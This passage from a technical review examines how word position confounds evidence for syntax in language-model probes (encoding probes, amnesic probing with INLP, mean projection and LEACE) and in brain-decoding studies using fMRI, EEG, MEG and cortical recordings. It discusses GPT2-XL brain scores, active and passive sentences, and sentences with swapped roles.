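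The result also depends on how the researcher encodes position. Suppose every sentence follows the pattern "The chef chopped the onion", and a linear probe has to say whether each word is the subject. Given only the position number p, the probe can't single out position 2, so its best accuracy is 80%, the same as always answering no. Adding a representation that only marks the second word would raise accuracy to 100%, and the representation would appear to add syntactic information. Giving the probe a separate yes-or-no input for each position prevents this.

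Hewitt and colleagues conditioned on the model's fixed word vectors, which controls for word identity rather than position.

### Predicting the representation from position and syntax

In May 2026, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the direction of the probe. Their *encoding probe* starts from a list of features, such as a word's position and its depth in the tree, and predicts the model's vector. It uses ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. They measure the share of variance in the vectors that the prediction misses:

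UV = (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares) = 1 − R²

They measure what a group of features contributes by leaving the group out, refitting the regression and seeing how much UV rises. If another group can supply the same information, UV rises little.

Shen and colleagues applied the probe to BERT and several speech models, using audiobook transcripts and recordings. One group of features, the "lexicon", was a fixed 100-number vector for each word. Another, "syntax", contained the word's part of speech, its type of dependency link, its depth in the tree and the depth of the whole tree. Leaving out either group increased UV in both BERT and the speech models, and leaving out the lexicon increased it more. They conclude that syntax contributes something that word identity does not explain.

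But the syntax group also contained the word's position and the length of the sentence. Shen and colleagues never left out position on its own, so some or all of the contribution credited to syntax could be due to position. The lexicon can't have made up for the missing position, because the fixed word vectors explained only about 1% of the variation in position (R² = 0.012).

Putting position and sentence length in their own group would fix this. Suppose that UV is 0.40 with all features, 0.42 without position, 0.45 without syntax and 0.60 without either. Removing both groups then raises UV by 0.20, of which 0.02 is unique to position and 0.05 is unique to syntax. Either group could account for the remaining 0.13, and the method can't divide it between them.

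A feature's contribution also depends on how many numbers describe it. When the researchers compressed the lexicon from 100 numbers to 25, its contribution for one speech model fell to about 57% of the original. A single number for position is therefore at a disadvantage against dozens of grammatical labels, and it can capture only a linear relationship. A feature can also be decodable even when its contribution is small. In a model tuned for speech recognition, a probe identified speakers with above-baseline accuracy, although speaker identity explained very little of the variance.

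### Does the model use what the probe finds?

If a syntactic probe still works after a sound correction for position, the vectors contain information about structure that position doesn't supply, but the model might not use it. *Amnesic probing* tests whether the model uses a property by deleting it from the vectors and checking whether the model's own predictions get worse.

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to delete information from BERT's final layer. In their main experiment, the model had to predict words that it could see in its input. A probe could tell whether a word starts a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer. Yet deleting this information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had no clear relationship to the effect of deletion. They suggest that BERT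 may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so a null result at one layer doesn't rule out use elsewhere.

Deleting dependency labels reduced word prediction to 7.1%, but deleting the same number of random directions reduced it to 12.3%. The deletion had covered 738 directions, and BERT's vectors have only 768 entries. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with INLP and two gentler methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, the difference between that label's average vector and the average of the rest. The table gives word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any deletion:

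| Method | Directions | Dependency labels deleted | Random directions deleted | Correct labels added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 87.1% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% | 96.6% |

With INLP, random deletion did more damage than deleting the labels, so that result is not evidence that BERT uses the labels. With the other two methods, random deletion had almost no effect, but deleting the labels lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, which is better evidence that BERT uses them. Adding the labels back restored performance.

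The deleted information may still include position. Elazar and colleagues give word position as an example of something that correlates with syntactic function and could be deleted along with it. Adding the correct labels back doesn't resolve this, because the labels also help predict position. A stricter test would delete only the information that distinguishes labels among words at the same position, then compare the damage with that from random deletion.

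Testing the model on a task that shouldn't need the deleted property also helps. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) deleted syntactic features with LEACE and found that word-by-word translation, which needs no syntax, got only slightly worse. Steering experiments, such as those with the polar probe, test whether the model uses a property by changing it instead of deleting it.

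### Probe scores and grammar tests in 32 models

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* tested 32 models of up to eight billion parameters and found no tendency for those with better syntactic probe scores to do better on a grammar test. We would expect this tendency if probes measured the syntax that models rely on. The paper used the structural probe, the version of it with a rotation and weights, and a probe that picks each word's head. The grammar test was BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence.

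Across the models, the structural probe's link score explained about 5% of the variation in grammar accuracy, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.117). The head-picking probe explained none. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only one had a significant relationship with any syntactic probe: the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to. For subject–verb agreement, the structural probe's relationship with accuracy was slightly negative and not significant.

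A score for the whole tree might hide how well the probe does on the one link that matters for a test, such as the link between a subject and its verb, so the researchers checked that link in four of the hardest sets. In three of them, the probe's success on the link matched the model's success on the sentence pair only about 40% to 60% of the time for most models. Two unrelated outcomes would match half the time if either were a coin flip.

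The study included a non-syntactic control probe because a model with better vectors in general might do well on both the probes and the grammar tests. The control probe predicted how far apart two words of the same part of speech are in GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. Even this probe's scores predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so the researchers warn that the result for words like "himself" could also be spurious.

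The control probe doesn't measure position, so the study can't show how much of the syntactic probes' scores came from linear distance. If models differ mainly in how clearly their vectors encode linear distance, that could be one reason the scores fail to predict grammar. Training another control probe on linear distance in the same 32 models would test this.

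## Does the same confound affect decoding from the brain?

Decoders trained on brain recordings have the same problem as probes, because human readers also meet most subjects before most objects. They also have a problem that probes don't, because a person reads the fifth word of a sentence later than the first, and other aspects of brain activity change in between.

### Word position is also elapsed time

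Many reading experiments show one word at a time at a fixed pace. If a new word appears every Δ seconds, the word at position p appears at

t = (p − 1)Δ

When words appear at a fixed pace, position and elapsed time are perfectly correlated. Varying the pace can separate them. At 450 ms per word, the eighth word appears after 3.15 seconds, but at 700 ms per word the reader has reached only the fifth word by then. The signal at 3.15 seconds would therefore differ between the two paces if it tracks position, but not if it tracks elapsed time.

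Several processes could change brain activity over the course of a sentence. Activity may build up as the reader combines more words. Later words are often easier to predict, and the reader may expect the sentence to end soon. Fatigue and wandering attention probably matter more over a passage or session than within a few seconds.

Responses to successive words also overlap. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that last about eight seconds after the neural activity. At two words per second, sixteen more words appear in that time. EEG and MEG, which record electrical and magnetic signals from outside the head, are much faster, but activity from the previous word can still be present when the next one appears.

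In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) show how strong the position signal can be. They reanalysed recordings from 97 electrodes on the surface of the cortex in five people who had read 52 eight-word sentences. The researchers who collected the data had found that activity rose from word to word. Feghhi and colleagues described each word with nine numbers that depended only on its position. One rose steadily through the sentence, and the other eight marked the word's place, with some blurring between neighbours.

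These nine numbers predicted the recordings about 91% as well as the vectors of GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They accounted for about 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. An untrained copy of GPT2-XL explained no detectable variance beyond what they did.

Feghhi and colleagues think the ramp is probably related to building up the meaning of the sentence, so regressing it out could remove real linguistic activity, as can happen with a model's vectors. But a ramp alone contains little information about which structure the reader has built, since it could rise in the same way through "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef".

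### When "syntax" includes word position

Wehbe, Murphy and colleagues (2014), in *Simultaneously Uncovering the Patterns of Brain Regions Involved in Different Story Reading*, counted a word's position in its sentence as a syntactic feature. They analysed fMRI data from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* at half a second per word. They described each word with 195 features, such as its length, its meaning and the characters mentioned. The other syntactic features were part of speech, punctuation and grammatical role.

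They trained a model to predict brain activity from the features, then used its predictions to decide which of two 40-second passages a person had been reading. With all the features and the whole brain, the model chose correctly 74% of the time, where chance is 50%. To map the brain, they repeated the test with one set of features and one small cube of brain tissue at a time. If the model could identify the passages from a cube using only the syntax features, they concluded that the region represented syntax.

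A region could pass this test without representing any grammar. At this pace, 40 seconds contain about 80 words, and two passages rarely divide into sentences at the same points. If a region's activity rose through each sentence and dropped at the full stop, its time course would differ between the passages, and each word's position in its sentence would be enough to predict the difference.

Wehbe and colleagues also mapped the three kinds of syntax feature separately:

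| Feature | Regions associated with it |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | further back in both temporal lobes; left inferior frontal gyrus |
| Grammatical role | further forward in both temporal lobes, including the tips; inferior frontal gyrus on both sides |
| Sentence length | where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, especially on the right |

"Sentence length" here seems to be the ordinal-position feature. Each fMRI image covered four words, so the researchers summed every feature over four words. The ordinal-position sum is 10 for the first four words of a sentence and 74 for words 17 to 20, so high values occur only in long sentences.

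The separate maps are more informative than the combined one, but they don't remove the confound. Each test used only one kind of feature, so the test for grammatical role could succeed in a region that tracks only position. The right-hemisphere regions associated with sentence length were also associated with the other syntax features and with the presence of dialogue. Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet ruled out effects of correlations between the feature sets. One way to do so would be to test whether position and role together predict a region's activity better than position alone, as in conditional probing.

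### How much of a language model's fit comes from simple features?

Researchers also compare language models with brains by predicting brain activity from a model's vectors. The prediction's accuracy is the model's *brain score*. In an influential 2021 study, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three datasets and found that GPT2-XL scored highest. They took this as evidence that the brain may also be optimised to predict the next word. Untrained models also did surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer architecture is itself somewhat brain-like.

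Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same three datasets, focusing on one in which people read short passages during fMRI. It contains two experiments, with nine and six participants. Each passage had three or four sentences. Each sentence stayed on screen for four seconds, after which the scanner took one image.

They first found a problem in how earlier studies had divided the data. Those studies had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as a training sentence. Brain activity changes slowly, and images taken a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading. A model given no information about language, only which images were close together in time, predicted the test data better than GPT2-XL did. On another dataset, of people listening to stories, its score was more than 100 times that of GPT2-XL.

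Keeping whole passages together in either the training or the test set removes this shortcut. It also reversed the pattern across GPT2-XL's layers, so that the middle layers, which had fitted the brain data worst with the random division, now fitted it best. On the story data, GPT2-XL's score fell to chance.

The new division does not remove the effect of a sentence's position in its passage, because every passage has a first sentence. Feghhi and colleagues therefore measured how much of GPT2-XL's fit simpler features could explain:

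share explained = 1 − (R² of simple features and GPT2-XL − R² of simple features) / R² of GPT2-XL

Here R² is the share of variance predicted in the test data. If adding GPT2-XL to the simple features doesn't improve the prediction, the share explained is 100%. They added the features in order of complexity:

| Features included | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
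| + fixed word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + vectors for word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| + syntactic vectors | 89.9% | 97.8% |

To make the syntactic vector for a sentence, they replaced its content words with others of the same kind, ran 100 such sentences through GPT2-XL and averaged the results. Adding these vectors last improved the score by only 3.7 and 5.3 percentage points, but these gains exclude anything the earlier features could also explain. Sentence length, for example, partly reflects structure.

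For the untrained GPT2-XL, sentence length and position explained 98.4% of the fit in one experiment and all of it in the other. Feghhi and colleagues explain how an untrained network can contain both:

- A nonlinear function in the first layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average. Adding up the vectors of all the words in a sentence makes this positive part grow with the number of words.
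- The position vectors are random before training, but sentences at the same place in their passages still share many of them.

In these fMRI results, "position" means a sentence's place in its passage, not a word's place in its sentence. A sentence's subject and object share that position, so it can't help a decoder tell them apart. It can still inflate a brain score, because sentences appeared eight seconds apart, with the fourth beginning 24 seconds after the first. The fMRI results are therefore a reason to distrust brain scores as evidence of shared syntax. The recordings from the cortical surface are more relevant to decoders of grammatical role, because position there meant a word's place in its sentence.

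All these percentages are shares of the variance that GPT2-XL predicted, which was only 3% to 4% of the total in the fMRI data. Much of that total is noise. Feghhi and colleagues caution that complex features might have a larger advantage in datasets with more recordings per person.

### Subjects and objects in both orders

The French EEG experiment in *Organization and Independence or Interdependence?* used both subject-first wording, such as "La fillette mange la pomme" ("the girl eats the apple"), and object-first wording, such as "La pomme que mange la fillette" ("the apple that the girl eats"). Position was the strongest distinction among nouns, followed by phrase type and then grammatical role. The signal for position lasted from about 50 to 400 ms after the noun appeared, and the main signal for role lasted from about 120 to 210 ms.

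Some of the position signal may come from what was on screen just before the noun. The experimenters measured activity relative to a baseline, the 250 ms before each word appeared. The article before each noun took up 110 ms of that baseline. For the other 140 ms, the screen was blank before the first noun but showed the verb before the last noun.

The design has a further weakness. One group of 18 people read only the standard phrases and another 18 read only the reversed ones. To compare subjects with objects across the four kinds of noun, one computes

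(subject first + subject last) − (object first + object last)

which is the same as

(subject first − object last) − (object first − subject last)

The first bracket is the difference between first and last nouns in the standard phrases, and the second is the same difference in the reversed phrases. An apparent effect of role could therefore arise because position affected the two groups differently. The role signal had a different pattern over time and across the scalp from the position signal, so a position effect that was only stronger in one group can't explain it, but one whose pattern differed between the groups could. Having everyone read both types of phrase would remove the differences between people, though not the effect of the extra word "que".

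In *Decoding words during sentence production*, Morgan, Devinsky and colleagues (2025) studied speech instead of reading. They recorded from the surface of the cortex while ten surgical patients described cartoons with sentences such as "The chicken poked Dracula" or "Dracula was poked by the chicken". They trained decoders to recognise the names of the six cartoon characters from recordings of the patients naming single pictures, then applied the decoders to the sentences. This avoids one form of the confound, because a decoder trained on single words can't learn where a word usually comes in a sentence.

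In active sentences, the decoders detected the subject and then the object, each as the patient said it. In passive sentences, they detected both nouns throughout the sentence. The inferior frontal gyrus mainly encoded the subject, and the middle frontal gyrus mainly encoded the object. Sensorimotor cortex, which controls articulation, followed the spoken order in both kinds of sentence.

In "Dracula was poked by the chicken", Dracula is the first noun, the subject and the patient, and any of these could explain the signal in the inferior frontal gyrus. Morgan and colleagues say they can't distinguish syntactic role from linear position, and that earlier work linking this region to linear order may support the explanation based on position.

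The two regions showed no such preference in active sentences, even though the patients produced about three times as many of them. A general code for subjects and objects, or for first and second nouns, should appear in both active and passive sentences. Morgan and colleagues suggest that speakers keep both nouns in working memory during passives because the order is unusual.

### Who did what, in actives and passives

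Passives are more useful for studying thematic roles because they reverse the order of agent and patient. Frankland and Greene, in *A representational asymmetry for composition in the human left-middle temporal gyrus* (2019), used fMRI data from 25 people who read sentences about a dog, a cat, a girl and a man. Each sentence appeared at random in the active or the passive, and both versions had the same labels. For each verb, one decoder had to identify which of the four characters was the patient, and another which was the agent.

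Chance is 25%, but scoring above it doesn't require a representation of roles. If half the sentences are passive, a perfect readout of various kinds of information would give these accuracies:

| What the region encodes | Identifying the patient | Identifying the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which two characters appear | 50% | 50% |
| The last character mentioned | 50% | 50% |
| The patient | 100% | 33% |

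Information about words or their order therefore helps equally with both roles. In part of the left middle temporal gyrus, the decoders identified the patient better than chance but not the agent, and the difference was significant (p = 0.02). This is good evidence that the region distinguishes the roles. A difference in position could explain this result only if the random assignment had left the actives and passives unbalanced.

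In a second experiment, 48 people read 240 unfamiliar sentences such as "the moose chased the cow". Frankland and Greene tried to predict brain activity from the words alone, from their surface order, and from several combinations of roles. In the middle temporal gyrus, the only model to reach significance combined the agent with a joint code for the verb and its patient. But it was not significantly better than the model that instead joined the verb with its agent (p = 0.21). Frankland and Greene report no direct comparison with the surface-order model, and that model's failure to reach significance is weak evidence that it was worse.

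Giglio, Hagoort and Ostarek (2024) used a similar approach for speech in *Neural encoding of semantic structures during sentence production*. Dutch speakers read a sentence, did a short number task and then said the sentence from memory. Half the sentences were active and half passive. The speakers produced a usable sentence in 94% of active trials and 92% of passive ones, so the usable data remained mostly balanced, unlike the data of Morgan and colleagues.

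The speakers still remembered the first noun more often than the second (93% vs. 86% of the time). A decoder could pick up this difference in memory, but because actives and passives were balanced, the difference would not consistently favour agents or patients.

The sentences were about musicians and athletes. Giglio and colleagues compared three ways of predicting brain activity from them:

| Model | What it contains for "The surfer kicks the musician" |
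|---|---|
| Bag of nouns | an athlete and a musician |
| Broad roles | athlete as agent, musician as patient |
| Narrow roles | athlete as kicker, musician as the one kicked |

All three models predicted activity in many frontal, temporal and parietal regions, and whole-brain comparisons found no significant difference between them. The role-based models may therefore have succeeded partly because they also contain the nouns.

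In a more sensitive analysis of six language regions, narrow roles predicted activity better than the bag of nouns in part of the left inferior frontal gyrus and in a region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. But narrow roles also include the verb. When Giglio and colleagues compared them with a model containing only the verbs, the advantage remained only in the left inferior frontal gyrus, and only during speech.

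Because of the passives, noun order can't easily explain that advantage, but word meaning might. One baseline contains only nouns and the other only verbs, so the narrow-roles model could beat both just by containing nouns and verbs together. A baseline with the nouns and the verb but no roles would be a stricter test.

### One word order, two structures

Arana, Schoffelen and colleagues (2021), in *MVPA does not reveal neural representations of hierarchical linguistic structure in MEG*, kept word order fixed and varied the structure. Ten German speakers read 200 sentences of nine words each, including the German versions of these two:

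- The child frightens the insect with the poisonous sting.
- The insect frightens the child with the poisonous sting.

In the first sentence, the phrase "with the poisonous sting" describes the insect, so it attaches to the noun. In the second, the phrase describes how the insect frightens the child, so it attaches to the verb. Both sentences have the same sequence of word classes, so a decoder can't use position to tell the structures apart. In other pairs, the researchers changed the verb instead of swapping the nouns. They trained their decoder on brain activity from the last word onwards, when the reader has enough information to choose a structure.

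The decoder stayed at chance for two seconds after the last word appeared. Labelling each sentence by the participant's own interpretation, collected in a later questionnaire, gave the same result.

Another decoder distinguished whether a person was reading a verb or a noun, with a peak accuracy of 67% 160 ms after the word appeared. This decoder did have a positional confound, because the verb was always the third word and the object noun the fifth. It did better than chance even before the word appeared, because a noun always came before the verb and an article before the object noun.

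Arana and colleagues therefore trained a control decoder to distinguish the same two positions in filler sentences, where the word classes varied. It was significantly less accurate than the noun–verb decoder until 460 ms after the word appeared, so position probably can't explain the whole 67%. But there were only 100 filler sentences, and having less training data could also have made the control less accurate.

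The decoder could also have used word form as a shortcut, since most of the verbs ended in "-t" and decoding was most accurate in visual areas. But it also did better than chance further forward in the brain, which suggests that it used more than how the words looked.

Arana and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the failure to decode structure:

- **Weak signals.** The word on the screen directly evokes the activity that distinguishes nouns from verbs. Activity related to an earlier verb or noun may be much weaker, and could be drowned out by the response to the last word.
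- **Variable timing.** Readers may take longer to work out some sentences than others. The relevant activity would then occur at different times, and a decoder that looks at one short window would miss it.
- **Effects on later words.** Some earlier studies found effects of attachment only on the words after the ambiguity was resolved. These sentences had no such words.
- **Shallow reading.** People may have understood who did what without working out the full structure. Only a quarter of the sentences came with a question, and not every question depended on the attachment.

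The answers to the questions partly support the last explanation. Participants averaged 88% correct on the fillers but 77% and 72% on the two types of ambiguous sentence, and some were at chance on these. In the questionnaire, however, they chose the intended structure 81% of the time, so most could work it out when asked.

Failure to decode phrase structure in ten people is weak evidence that the brain doesn't represent it. But the contrast shows that being able to decode word class from a set of recordings doesn't guarantee that phrase structure can be decoded from them too.

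### Sentences with the same words in different roles

*When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025; revised May 2026) compares brains and models on sentences that share most of their words. Thirty people read 108 sentences during fMRI. The sentences came in six sets of 18, each built from a sentence such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added details or replaced a word. Others swapped the roles, so that the director brought the cameraman to the equipment.

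The researchers measured how similar the brain's responses were for each pair of sentences, and how similar each model's representations were. They then correlated the two sets of similarities. This makes it possible to compare very different kinds of model without fitting a decoder. They also asked a separate group of people to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning. For the 918 pairs within the six sets, the average correlations were:

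| Model | With activity in language regions | With human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Average result for five transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the sentence's meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word vectors for each role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The transformers matched the brain better than averaged word vectors did, but worse than the role-based model. They tended to represent sentences with swapped roles as similar, whereas the brain's responses to them differed more. Across all 5,778 sentence pairs, most of which share few words, the differences between models were much smaller. Ordinary sentences can hide this weakness because models can match the brain's similarities just by detecting shared words.

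These sentences control for shared words but not for position. All of them are active, so swapping the agent and the patient also swaps their positions. Adding passive sentences would show whether the brain's responses depend on the roles or on word order.

Sentence length is a further complication. Longer sentences stayed on screen longer, from two to seven seconds, and the analysis used the middle three seconds. Fodor and colleagues found that any two long sentences produced similar brain activity, whatever they meant. Controlling for this effect, or for similarity in visual areas, left the ranking of the models much the same. A reviewer of the first version of *When word order matters* noted that the graph model still matched visual cortex best, which may be a remaining effect of length or appearance.

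Another reviewer objected that a low correlation doesn't show that transformers lack syntax, since their vectors may contain it along with much else. Fodor and colleagues agree, and claim only that the similarities between transformer vectors differ from those in the brain. Their results support this distinction. When they asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the same sentence pairs were, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any model in the table. They also used GPT-4 to label the roles for the role-based model that matched the brain best.

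The human ratings barely correlated with brain activity for these pairs. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks differed too much, because the raters compared two sentences directly while the people in the scanner read one at a time. The weak correlation for human ratings makes the small positive correlations for the role-based models harder to interpret. If the brain measure reflected sentence meaning well, one would expect people's judgements of meaning to match it at least as closely as the models do.
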